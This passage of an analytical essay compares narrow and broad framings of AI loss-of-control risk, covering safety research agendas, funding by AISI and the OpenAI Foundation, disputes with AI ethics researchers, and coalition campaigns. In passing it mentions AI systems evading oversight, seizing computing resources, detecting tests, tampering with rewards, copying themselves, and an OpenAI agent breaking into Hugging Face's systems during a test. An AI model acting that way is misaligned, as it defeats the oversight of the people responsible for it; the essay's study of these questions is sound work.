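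| Policy research | Excluded | Excluded |

The change is smaller than the new heading suggests. Much of the resilience section covers work that the first edition listed under control, such as watermarking AI-generated content, tracing where a model came from, tracking computing hardware and verifying the identity of AI agents. The new topics include monitoring how developers use AI inside their own companies, and designing markets, contracts and reputation systems for AI agents.

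Both editions count passive as well as active loss of control, so even the first defined the problem more broadly than the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But Song and colleagues then wrote almost entirely about the active kind. They listed abilities that would help a system undermine control, such as evading oversight or seizing computing resources, and stressed how much experts disagree about how likely this is.

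Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues keep that list of abilities and add that people could also lose control through "gradual, systemic changes", as AI systems gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. They cite Kulveit and colleagues' paper on gradual disempowerment, which came out in January 2025, about three months before the first conference. The first edition didn't cite it. Stuart Russell, who had helped write *TASRA* in 2023, sat on both committees. So the broad arguments were available to at least some of the people involved in 2025, but resilience still got one paragraph.

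The authors say they made resilience a separate area because misuse and malfunctions had grown in between, showing that preventing harm isn't enough. Their examples include a largely automated series of cyberattacks that used an Anthropic model, suicides in which chatbots played some part, and a one-year rise of more than 26,000% in realistic AI videos that appear to show child sexual abuse. Their explanation doesn't include gradual disempowerment.

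Gradual disempowerment has little part in the priorities either. A note for policymakers at the front of the 2026 edition lists the most urgent research on loss of control, including tests that still work when a model detects signs that it is being tested, clear red lines, and ways to check AI systems that supervise other AI systems. Nothing on the list is about people losing influence to obedient systems. The main text calls for "understanding gradual disempowerment dynamics" and for informed conversations about keeping control of institutions, but this is much vaguer than its recommendations for testing models. The section on institutions for AI agents is more specific, but its proposals are mostly about making agents cooperate and follow rules.

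Events therefore seem to have widened this agenda more than arguments about disempowerment did. That conclusion relies on the committee's stated reason, and a committee that needs agreement from companies and participants from 13 countries will tend to give a reason that nobody disputes. Events also don't determine what belongs on a safety agenda, because someone who thought AI safety was only about stopping misaligned systems from seizing power could have read about the same videos and considered them a policing problem, not an AI safety problem.

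Neither edition can show whether a broader framing leads to governance research, because both exclude policy research from the start. This is unfortunate, since recent incidents seem to show a need for it. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues write that many of these incidents were preventable with existing methods, but that market incentives alone weren't enough to get developers to use them. New techniques won't fix those incentives. They conclude that robust policies are also needed, but their list omits research on which policies would work.

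### What funders paid for

An organization can list a priority without funding it, so budgets should be better evidence than published priorities. But few of the available figures separate narrow work from broad work.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run a programme under each of the narrow and broad framings. Its Alignment Project, a fund with government, corporate and charitable backers, began with £15 million in 2025. By February 2026 it had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The other programme funds research on what happens when AI becomes embedded in systems such as healthcare and energy. Its awards total about £4 million, according to Cummings (2026) in *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*.

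That is nearly seven to one in favour of alignment, or more than five to one without OpenAI's contribution. Alignment grants also averaged about £450,000, against £200,000 for systemic safety. But systemic safety is only a rough stand-in for resilience, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) intended those awards as seed money, with larger ones to follow. The alignment funding isn't guaranteed to continue. The government announced a second round in February, but AISI now says in *The Alignment Project* that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

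The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has grown so fast that its yearly totals are hard to compare. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that it gave away about $7.6 million in 2024, including $950,000 for research at Berkeley on aligning superhuman AI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts its 2025 grants at about $41 million. Of that, $40.5 million went to 208 nonprofits under a programme for community organisations, which would leave roughly half a million dollars for alignment, resilience and everything else.

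The sums then became much larger. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor (2026) promised a combined $1 billion or more over the following year for life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes. Within a few months, the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, according to Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports that by December the Foundation had approved $1 billion in eight months and paid out several hundred million, but gives no breakdown by programme.

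Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the resilience programme, describes what looks like a change of framing. The early OpenAI team thought that making AI good for society depended mainly on solving technical alignment. The Foundation now considers alignment "only one part of the puzzle", and its grants will also cover biosecurity, cyber defence and AI's effects on young people. This is roughly what one would expect if framing influences funding.

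That reading has two problems. First, the fourth part of the resilience programme is model safety, which Zaremba describes as making models truthful, reliable and aligned with human intent. Zaremba doesn't say how the $130 million divides among the four parts, so an unknown share of this apparently broad spending is for narrow work. Second, the Foundation became much richer at about the same time. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 left it with holdings worth about $167 billion by the end of that year. A funder with $130 million to give away can address more risks than one with $7.6 million, whatever it thinks about misalignment.

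The Foundation's largest known commitment in this area is outside the resilience programme. In May 2026 it set aside $250 million to study AI's effects on jobs and the economy, according to La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026). This could count as work on gradual disempowerment if the research covers workers' influence as well as their incomes.

Among funders not backed by an AI company, the Hewlett Foundation (2026) has committed $100 million over five years to protecting critical infrastructure, reducing the security risks of AI and other new technologies, and supporting global governance. It frames this work as a matter of security and public safety rather than as a response to loss of control. Some governance grants are much smaller. Founders Pledge, for example, lists $100,000 for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that wants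 to build public support for the country's AI safety work.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, matters more than most of these because it has been the field's largest philanthropic funder. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* puts Coefficient Giving's funding at around $12 million, which mainly shows that the British fund was large by the field's standards. Comparing alignment with governance would instead require a count of Coefficient Giving's own grants by topic and year, and that split remains unchecked. None of the totals above include separate figures for interpretability or control.

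Grant totals also exclude what AI companies spend on their own models. Zaremba calls those resources substantial. Including them would probably make narrow work a much larger share of the total.

### What else could explain the pattern

Incidents explain some of the spending about as well as they explain the Singapore Consensus. In March 2026, Taylor listed children, biosecurity and model safety as the resilience programme's initial concerns. Anthropic then revealed Claude Mythos Preview, a model much better at hacking than its predecessors, and Zaremba's later list added cyber defence. The timing is consistent with the model having prompted the addition, but neither Taylor nor Zaremba gives that as the reason.

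OpenAI promised $1 billion in September to help operators of essential American services defend themselves against cyberattacks. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026), the company had been under greater scrutiny since July, when one of its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. The commitment includes AI tools, training and technical help, so it might be a response to the incident, a way to win future customers, or both. The size of the sum doesn't show which.

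Technical change can also lead people to favor resilience without changing how they state the risk. Goemans, Altman and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, argue this in a position paper. Most safety rules assume that a developer can find out what a model can do before releasing it. But users can now get much more out of a finished model by letting it compute for longer, connecting it to tools, or giving it data that the developer never had. In one case, a small open model that used more computation on its answers performed as well as larger reasoning models. If tests before release miss more and more of what people can do with a model, somebody has to prepare for what the tests miss. This argument applies equally to misaligned and obedient systems.

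A shortage of researchers is a less convincing explanation for the imbalance at AISI. Griffin (2026) reports in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* that the Alignment Project drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions and funded about 7% of the applications. But broader work also attracts many applicants. When OpenAI offered money for projects on economic opportunity and social resilience, more than 400 people and organisations applied for 14 places, a success rate of at most 3.5%. The Korea Times' *OpenAI partners with Yonsei University for advanced AI research* (2026) gives the total funding as $1 million plus up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's models. That averages about $71,000 in cash per project, less than a sixth of AISI's average alignment grant.

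The number of applications doesn't measure their quality, and people apply for whatever is on offer. Still, it is hard to argue from these numbers that nobody wants to do the broader work.

Ease of measurement seems to matter more. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues describe research on AI's wider effects on society as "greatly under-emphasized", and attribute this to the effects being systemic and partly in the future. In the 2025 edition, Song and colleagues called this research very challenging but did not call it neglected.

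The spending fits this explanation fairly well. Defences against engineered pandemics and cyberattacks, which belong to the broad framing, receive a lot of money. They also have much clearer targets than gradual disempowerment, such as how early a hospital detects an outbreak or how quickly a utility patches its software. The money seems to go to the broad risks that people can already measure. If framing were the main influence, funders who adopt a broad framing might be expected to support all the main broad risks.

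Company interest is harder to judge. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic all back the Alignment Project. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the AI Safety Fund is worth over $10 million, pays for safety research on the most advanced models, and had support from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and charities. Companies benefit from models that do as they're told. In Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, OpenAI states that its money doesn't influence which projects the Alignment Project selects. Even if that is true, a company chooses the subject of the research when it gives to an alignment fund.

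Commercial interest plausibly leads AI companies to favour any work that makes AI easier to sell over work that might limit sales, such as studies of how to cap the share of decisions that AI makes. This doesn't simply favour the narrow framing, since OpenAI's largest commitment is for cyber defence. The Hewlett Foundation and the OpenAI Foundation both fund protection against biological and cyber threats, but only Hewlett names rules for governing the technology as a main area. We would expect this difference if company interest shaped funding, but two foundations are far too few to show that it does.

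### A comparison that would isolate framing

These explanations overlap so much that more budget figures alone won't separate them, but a funder could separate them with an experiment. The funder would send many institutions the same call for proposals, with the same budget and eligible topics, but randomly assign each an introduction that used either the narrow or the broad framing. Reviewers who hadn't seen the introductions would sort the proposals into alignment, interpretability, control, governance and resilience.

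Both groups would face the same incidents, available researchers and company interest on average, so a consistent difference between their proposals would have to come from the introductions. If about as many institutions took part as applied to the Alignment Project, split evenly between the groups, the experiment would usually detect a shift of about 13 percentage points in the share proposing governance work. The reviewers could also record how measurable each project's goal was. If the broad introduction produced more proposals on biosecurity but none on disempowerment, that would suggest framing matters only where researchers can already see a workable project.

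This would test what researchers propose, whereas the AISI figures are about what funders choose. To test funders' choices, a funder could give two panels the same proposals, describe the risk differently to each, and compare their rankings.

Researchers could also study much larger sums without running an experiment. OpenAI's foundation, Anthropic and Elon Musk have together promised nearly $300 billion to philanthropy, and as of October 2026 La Nación found no detailed plans for the companies' funds. Researchers could record now how each donor describes the danger, what its company sells and which incidents have embarrassed it, then publish a separate prediction of its grants based on each factor. This would be useful only if the predictions differed, so a donor that talks about gradual disempowerment but sells AI agents to governments would be a particularly good case to study.

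## How each framing affects alliances with AI ethics researchers

Many AI ethics researchers think that people who warn about extinction get too much of the limited money for AI research and of lawmakers' limited attention. Some safety researchers think the ethics community asks for things nobody knows how to build. Roytburg and Miller call these complaints the distraction argument and the scoping argument, and suggest that they help keep the two communities apart.

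### What each side complains about

According to the distraction argument, worry about unlikely catastrophes diverts researchers, funding and public concern from harms that are already happening. Many of these harms fall on marginalised groups, who on this view must wait for justice until the speculative risks have been dealt with. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes this line as typical of the critics.

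Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make a more recent version of the argument. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that few of them considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. They want researchers to spend less time on the worst imaginable outcome and more on how society already uses AI. But they searched for papers in September 2024, a few months before Kulveit and colleagues published a paper on gradual disempowerment that deals largely with institutions and power. Their complaint fits the narrow framing better than the broad one.

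According to the scoping argument, ethics recommendations aren't specific enough, because an engineer can't do much with a call for "justice" or "inclusivity" unless somebody explains what to change in the model or its training. This is unfair to much ethics research. In a count of safety and ethics papers, *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that about 40% of ethics papers were on fairness and about 22% on privacy, and both subjects involve plenty of mathematics. At the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML, almost half the ethics papers are about privacy. The scoping argument is stronger for papers on governance, participation and accountability, which appear mostly at the ethics community's own conferences.

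The narrow framing gives engineers something definite to work on, but it tends to attract the distraction argument because it leaves out most present harms. The broad framing can include present harms, but its supporters then tend to face the scoping argument themselves, because "ecosystem alignment" gives an engineer no more definite a task than "justice" does.

### The pause letter

The best-known quarrel between the communities began in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked in an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, whether to risk losing control of civilisation. The letter's signatories, who numbered 27,565 by early May, wanted AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

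"Pause Giant AI Experiments", a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, stated the risk fairly broadly. It asked whether people should let machines flood the world with propaganda or automate away all the jobs. It called for watermarks on synthetic media, independent audits, legal liability for harm, and institutions to cope with AI's effects on democracy. Its first footnote cited Bostrom and Carlsmith alongside "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues.

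Several of the researchers who wrote the paper objected to the letter that cited it. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes one of them, Margaret Mitchell: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

The paper's authors then wrote a joint reply, which DAIR (2023), a research institute that Gebru founded, published on its website. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, which they had proposed themselves in 2021. They also agreed that unelected technology leaders shouldn't make such decisions alone. Their objections were mostly about responsibility and who gets a say:

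- Talk of "powerful digital minds" treats the machines as the ones acting, when the companies that build them should be accountable.
- The letter ignores harms such as the exploitation of workers, the taking of data without permission, and the concentration of power in a few hands.
- Its signatories expect society to "adapt" to AI, as though companies had no choice about what to build.
- The people most affected should have a say, including gig workers, artists, and workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems.

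They also attributed the letter's priorities to longtermism, the view that people today should give great weight to the far future, and called it a dangerous ideology.

The reply went too far in saying that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, in which it included the spread of synthetic media. The letter's first question was about propaganda, and the letter also asked for watermarks. Other critics were more careful. AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* accepts that misinformation, safety and effects on work are all risks, "but not in the way the letter implies".

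The dispute is some evidence against the idea that a broader statement of the risk will bring ethics researchers on board. The letter already covered propaganda, jobs and democracy, and it cited the relevant paper. Its critics objected to the language about minds that might "outsmart" people, and to the impression that the signatories had decided what the problem was without them. Listing more risks wouldn't have addressed either objection. This is only one case, though, and the critics already distrusted the organisation behind the letter.

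Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, in *Views on AI Aren't Binary* (2024), write that this exchange made the tension between the communities much more widely known. They think the resulting picture of two opposed camps is mostly false and that it has outlasted the original dispute.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

The distraction argument, that talk of extinction draws attention away from current harms, is partly a factual claim, so it should be possible to check. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break it into steps and question the causal ones. One version is that talk of extinction makes AI sound impressive and so attracts hype and investment. They suggest a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and faster development then made more people worry about extinction. Even if the talk did attract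 investment, it wouldn't follow that anybody did less about bias or surveillance. They find it more plausible that technology executives who resist regulation while offering to regulate themselves draw attention away from current harms, although whether talk of extinction made those executives prominent is a separate question.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction argument on the public in three survey experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to a control group that read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't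 affect the answers. Participants then rated which outcomes AI could cause, how likely each was, and how much it would matter.

The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they corrected for the risk that some would look true by chance.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Clear after correction? |
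|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm, if it happened | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | Borderline |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

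If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings for those harms should have fallen. Only one rating fell, and the larger third experiment didn't reproduce the fall. In that experiment, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. So a few frightening headlines don't seem to make ordinary people care less about bias or job losses.

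That conclusion is weaker than the paper's title. Participants answered soon after reading five headlines, which is far less exposure than years of coverage. The survey also let them give every risk a high score, whereas a minister with time for only one bill has to choose between risks. Most people who make the distraction argument are worried about choices like the minister's. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review that covers the dispute, interprets the experiments similarly, as evidence against distraction in individuals that leaves open the effects on institutional agendas, funding and regulation.

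The evidence on institutions is thinner and mixed. In October 2023, five months after the statement on extinction, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that covered discrimination, privacy and job losses as well as security. Two days later, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for public-interest AI work, much of it on current harms. Bareis and colleagues, however, cite critics of SB 1047, a vetoed California bill on catastrophic harm. These critics thought such bills steered American lawmakers towards speculative threats. None of this evidence shows what governments and foundations would have done without the warnings about extinction.

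### How separate the communities are

Roytburg and Miller measured the gap by looking at who writes papers with whom. They began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove any that weren't mainly about either subject. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

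They labelled a paper as pure safety if it matched only safety keywords, pure ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and mixed otherwise. They labelled authors the same way, by combining the scores of all their papers. They then built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and found that 83.1% of co-author links joined people in the same community. With two communities of similar size, random pairing would give about 50%.

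The labels make this figure hard to interpret. Roytburg and Miller classed only 9.5% of the papers but 51% of the repeat authors as mixed. So about half of the people in the network had written papers that matched keywords from both lists, though often the matches were in different papers.

Roytburg and Miller also describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors who work exclusively on one subject, which can't be right under their own definitions. A paper counts towards the label of everyone who wrote it, so an author with only safety papers can't have written one with an author who has only ethics papers, and 100% of links among such authors would be within one community. The calculation probably assigned mixed authors to whichever side they leaned towards. The other published figures fit this reading, since they combine to 83.1% only if there are two groups. If 73.5% of safety authors'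 links and 68.2% of ethics authors' links are with their own side, then for every 100 links between the two sides there are about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 links, or 83.1%, are within one side.

Part of the separation is automatic, because writing a paper together moves both authors' labels in the same direction. Roytburg and Miller compared their network with versions in which they had randomly shuffled the labels or rewired the links. But either change also removes the automatic part, so the comparison doesn't measure its size.

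The keywords are a rough guide. "Interpretability" is on the safety list, although ethics researchers also study how to explain automated decisions. The safety list has "AI transparency" and the ethics list has "transparency", so a single phrase could make a paper mixed. The ethics list also includes "AI governance", "power dynamics" and "economic displacement", which are central to broad framings of AI risk, while "power-seeking" and "loss of control" are on the safety list. A paper on gradual disempowerment might well count as mixed, or even as ethics.

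The study's most striking claim is that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the communities, and Roytburg and Miller repeat it in the version they published in July 2026. Their results table, however, measures authors rather than papers. It shows that 88.1% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics researchers pass through the best-connected 5% of authors. When they shuffled the labels at random, the share was still 86.4%. Most research networks depend heavily on a few prolific people, so the high share is weak evidence of anything particular to safety and ethics.

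Safety researchers are within five co-authorship steps of a given ethics researcher in 16.9% of cases, compared with 21.5% if the safety and ethics labels were assigned at random. The gap is real but not enormous. Two ethics researchers are within five steps of each other only 15.0% of the time, so the ethics community is also rather scattered.

Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, partly because they aren't peer-reviewed and partly to avoid counting papers twice. This excludes a lot of safety research, including much of what AI companies produce. They also point out that researchers can read and use each other's work without coauthoring papers.

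### Problems both communities work on

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) looked at what papers are about instead of who wrote them. For ethics, they collected all 1,770 papers published at the AIES and FAccT conferences from 2018 to July 2025. For safety, they took the 383 papers from their earlier review and added 1,397 from 35 organisations and some individual researchers. One author read every title and abstract, in random order, and assigned each paper up to three risks and up to three remedies.

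Researchers have found that the AI ethics and AI safety communities each study some subjects that the other mostly doesn't. Ethics researchers study how software manages people at work, how to challenge an automated decision, and who is harmed by AI's environmental effects. Safety researchers study agents that tamper with their own rewards, AI systems that improve themselves, and models whose written reasoning doesn't match how they reached an answer. Ethics researchers also often involve people affected by AI in their studies, which safety researchers almost never do.

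There is also a good deal of overlap, though the two communities tend to approach the same problem with different questions.

| Shared problem | What ethics researchers tend to ask | What safety researchers tend to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining decisions | Can the person affected understand the decision and contest it? | What is the model doing inside, and can anyone monitor or control it? |
| Benchmarks | Do they measure whether outcomes are fair? | Do they measure reliability, misuse and dangerous abilities? |
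| Governance | Who is liable when something goes wrong? | Will the system stay reliable throughout its use? |
| Training data | Where did the data come from, and was it legal to use? | What has the model memorised, and what can it do as a result? |
| Changing conditions | Does the system remain fair? | Does the system still work? |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also turned each abstract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the safety and ethics abstracts year by year. The two sets have become more alike, mainly because safety abstracts have moved closer to the average ethics abstract. This might mean that safety researchers increasingly study social problems, as one would expect if the broad framing were spreading. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that the cause may be researchers using the same AI tools to write their abstracts.

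A change in safety research itself could be another cause. *Whose Safety?* reports that agent foundations, the most theoretical part of the field, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, while work on attacking and restricting models grew quickly. Papers about chatbots that people use will resemble ethics papers more closely than papers about idealised agents do.

Besides counting papers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways the AI safety and AI ethics communities deal with each other. In *radical confrontation*, people mainly try to discredit the other side. In *disengagement*, they avoid the disagreement, often by saying they would rather concentrate on technical work. In *compartmentalised coexistence*, they share conferences and committees but divide the subject, with one group taking fairness and the other alignment. In *critical bridging*, they set out where they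 disagree and work together where they can.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour critical bridging but don't dismiss confrontation, which can expose assumptions that people leave unchallenged out of politeness. The replies to the pause letter, for example, raised a serious point about accountability and also accused the other side of following a dangerous ideology. Coexistence is more comfortable, but shared problems can go unstudied, and each community may reinvent ideas that the other already has.

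### What each framing offers ethics researchers

The broad framing gives the two communities more to agree about. The reply to the pause letter criticized the concentration of power. Two months later, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) argued that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. That is close to Nielsen's view that AI is dangerous because of the power it gives people. A researcher who holds the narrow framing might accept all of this and still think other people should work on it.

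Sharing concerns with ethics researchers can affect what safety researchers ask for. Suppose a government is considering whether to let only three companies train the most advanced models. Under the narrow framing, this is attractive because three companies are easier to inspect than thirty. Ethics researchers would object that it gives those three enormous power. Safety researchers who hold the broad framing would object for the same reason, since they want to prevent, among other things, a few people using obedient AI to take power.

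Ethics researchers may see the broad framing as an attempt to take over their subject. They have studied surveillance, low-paid data work and automated management for years. If people from another field announce that institutions using AI might leave humans without influence, and cite mostly each other, they will seem to be claiming credit for a problem they have only just noticed. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn of a worse possibility, in which people invoke the other community's concerns as cover without changing their own priorities.

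Broad framings usually describe the risk as "humans" or "humanity" losing control, as though everyone had control now. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes a focus on the experiences of affected communities as distinctive of AI ethics. From that point of view, a worker who filters violent material for a few dollars an hour never had much control to lose, and a theory of disempowerment that starts from the average human leaves that worker out. Chin and colleagues partly avoid this problem because they treat control as something that particular people have over particular things.

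The narrow framing avoids disputes over which field covers what. Somebody who tests whether a model will copy itself to another server isn't claiming to know anything about hiring software, so safety and ethics researchers can leave each other alone. But people who state the risk narrowly often go on to rank it above everything else, as Hinton did when comparing it with Gebru's concerns. The narrow framing doesn't require this ranking, and Carlsmith's six premises don't include any claim about how much bias matters. Still, a researcher who hears that her subject isn't really about safety will probably take it as a judgement of its importance, and later funding decisions may confirm that she was right.

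The narrow framing therefore fits coexistence best. The broad framing makes both critical bridging and confrontation more likely, because both communities then claim the same problems as their own. These are informed guesses, however. Hoes and Gilardi surveyed the general public, so we can't tell from their results which framing would make an ethics researcher more willing to work with a safety researcher.

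### Whether to draw a boundary at all

One response is to stop treating the communities as separate fields. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They call this the Safety Conception and contrast it with the Catastrophic Conception, which holds that the field is mainly about catastrophes that future systems might cause. Under their definition, work on bias, privacy and misinformation fully counts as AI safety.

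Critics of the narrow framing argue that it draws a sharp boundary between problems that have the same explanation. A language model produces hate speech for the same reason it produces bomb-making instructions: its training data contained similar material. They also argue that many research methods don't depend on the size of the harm. Two teams could run nearly identical experiments on a current model, and only the team that mentioned future catastrophes would count as doing safety research.

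Their other argument is practical. If a field considers only catastrophic harm, it will automatically give low priority to some projects that would prevent a lot of harm, and officials will ignore the experts who work on them. They add that a company could use the Catastrophic Conception to talk about safety while resisting rules on the products it sells today.

Work on catastrophes might lose out in a wider field, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that it would lose only its automatic priority. If it reduces harm more than other work does, a field that judges projects on their merits will still put it first. They suspect that it doesn't reduce harm more, in which case the wider field would be safer.

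This reply is a little too easy because it defines the wider field as one that ranks projects purely by how much harm they are expected to prevent, and such a field would prevent harm well almost by definition. Real funders can't see expected harm and tend to pay for what they can measure, which would put work on slow or unprecedented dangers at a disadvantage. A separate field for catastrophes might be a crude way to protect that work.

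Harding and Kirk-Giannini also concede that even their wide definition leaves out part of AI ethics. Questions about who may legitimately hold power, or what justice requires for people an AI system has already harmed, aren't mainly about reducing harm. An ethics researcher could accept the rest of their argument and still not want to join a field called safety.

Some of their recommendations are fairly modest. They want researchers on both kinds of harm to publish in the same places, and funders to support projects that don't mention catastrophe. They also think AI companies shouldn't have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. Bristow and colleagues disagree, and suggest keeping both concerns inside one institution but giving them to different teams. A single team would more easily notice problems with a common cause, but separate teams protect the smaller group's budget, which may matter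 more to people who already think the other side is taking their resources.

### Sharing problems instead of merging

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish between bridging communities, worldviews and problems, and concentrate on problems, which is a less ambitious aim. Two researchers who disagree completely about extinction can still both want benchmarks that companies can't game. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh hope this kind of work will bring the communities closer, but they don't make that a condition.

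Roytburg and Miller want the communities to become a single discipline eventually, but their practical suggestions mostly fit the same approach. One is a benchmark that a model passes only if it resists attempts to get around its safeguards and treats different groups fairly. They also suggest that the communities trade methods. Ethics researchers could use interpretability tools to find out why a model discriminates, and safety researchers who want AI systems to follow "human values" could learn from ethics researchers how to ask people what they value.

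A team could audit the inside of a hiring model whether its members were worried about discrimination, deception or both, so projects like this don't depend on the framing. They also give each side less reason to make its usual complaint, because they address a present harm and their target is something an engineer can build.

Bristow and colleagues also suggest testing disputed claims, as Hoes and Gilardi did with the distraction argument, and publicly acknowledging agreement with the other side. If everyone in a community assumes that the rest of it is hostile, people with mixed views will keep quiet. The reply to the pause letter did agree with some of the letter's recommendations, but only in half a sentence.

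Work on shared problems won't resolve conflicts where the communities want incompatible things, as they probably do with models that anyone can download. Safety researchers mostly study how people could misuse these models, while others value them as a check on the power of a few large companies. A joint research project could measure both effects, but a government would still have to decide whether to allow the next release. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh deliberately exclude such conflicts from their study, and accept that they may therefore underestimate how useful confrontation can be when a compromise would weaken the rules.

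## How each framing affects public campaigns and laws

Governments rarely decide on AI laws on researchers' advice alone. Unions, churches, parents' groups and consumer advocates also lobby on AI, and most of them have no settled view on whether misaligned systems would seek power. Anyone campaigning for a law has to work out how closely these partners need to agree with them about the danger.

### Agreeing on a measure without agreeing on why

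People worried about present AI harms and people worried about future ones may need to agree on very little to work together. In 2021 the policy researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas suggested that the two groups should look for "incompletely theorized agreements". They took the term from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who used it for judges who agree on how to decide a case but not on the theory behind the decision. In AI policy, it means that people back the same measure for their own reasons, without trying to settle their deeper dispute.

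People with different concerns about AI can support the same law without persuading each other to share those concerns. If a legislature considered requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, a safety researcher might want the reports because a model that evades its monitors at one company may soon do the same at another. A union might want them because workers are often the first people hurt, and a consumer group might want them as evidence for lawsuits.

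Groups that frame AI risk differently can agree on a measure only while their separate reasons all support it. Once the legislature asks which incidents count as serious, each group will probably want a different list. Agreeing on priorities is even harder, because nobody can rank two dangers without some theory of what matters.

### The case for a coalition against AI companies

Gideon Futerman, who came to AI from the study of solar geoengineering, argued in 2023 for something more ambitious. The argument goes roughly like this:

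1. AI systems cause harm because companies choose to build them and people choose to deploy them. If everyone stopped, both the existential and the ordinary harms would stop.
2. A handful of companies make most of these choices with hardly any oversight, whether their systems are close to superintelligence or are much stupider than they look.
3. So people who disagree about what AI can do still face the same opponents, and want many of the same things, such as slower research, less hype and more public scrutiny.
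4. They would have more political power together, so they should form a coalition.

Futerman's main precedent is geoengineering, where fairly small coalitions held up development of the technology for at least a decade.

This requires more agreement than Stix and Maas ask for, because members have to accept that corporate power is the root of the problem. Someone who holds the narrow framing might not accept that, because if misaligned systems are dangerous whoever builds them, a public laboratory under close democratic control could still cause a catastrophe.

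One online critic also objected that if AI is only moderately harmful, its benefits might outweigh the harm, leaving little reason to halt research. Futerman replied that the argument was for people who already think the risks are too high. That's fair, but it means that members of the coalition have to agree roughly on how bad things are. Another critic pointed out that the US and China treat AI as a core national interest, which makes it harder to stop than the technologies in Futerman's examples. Futerman answered that only a few private companies could build the most advanced systems, and that neither government may want companies to become so powerful.

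Critics also worried that each group's goals would be diluted, and that people would stop saying what they believed for fear that their allies would find it weird. A defender replied that the groups need to cooperate only on selected projects. Limiting cooperation this way makes the proposal safer, but also much closer to what Stix and Maas had already suggested.

### Four campaigns compared

Several campaigns since then have tried to bring together people with very different worries about AI.

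| Campaign | Who has joined | How the danger is described | Main demand | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | More than 71,000 signatories | Broadly: obsolescence, lost freedoms, lost control, extinction | No superintelligence until two conditions hold | Who judges whether they hold |
| Pro-human declaration, January–March 2026 | Unions, religious groups, parents' groups, consumer groups, AI safety groups | Broadly: a "race to replace" people in most parts of life | 33 principles | Which come first |
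| Lawsuit against five AI companies, November 2026 | Four nonprofits | Mostly as systems that their makers can't control | No models more capable than each company's current best | How to measure "more capable" |
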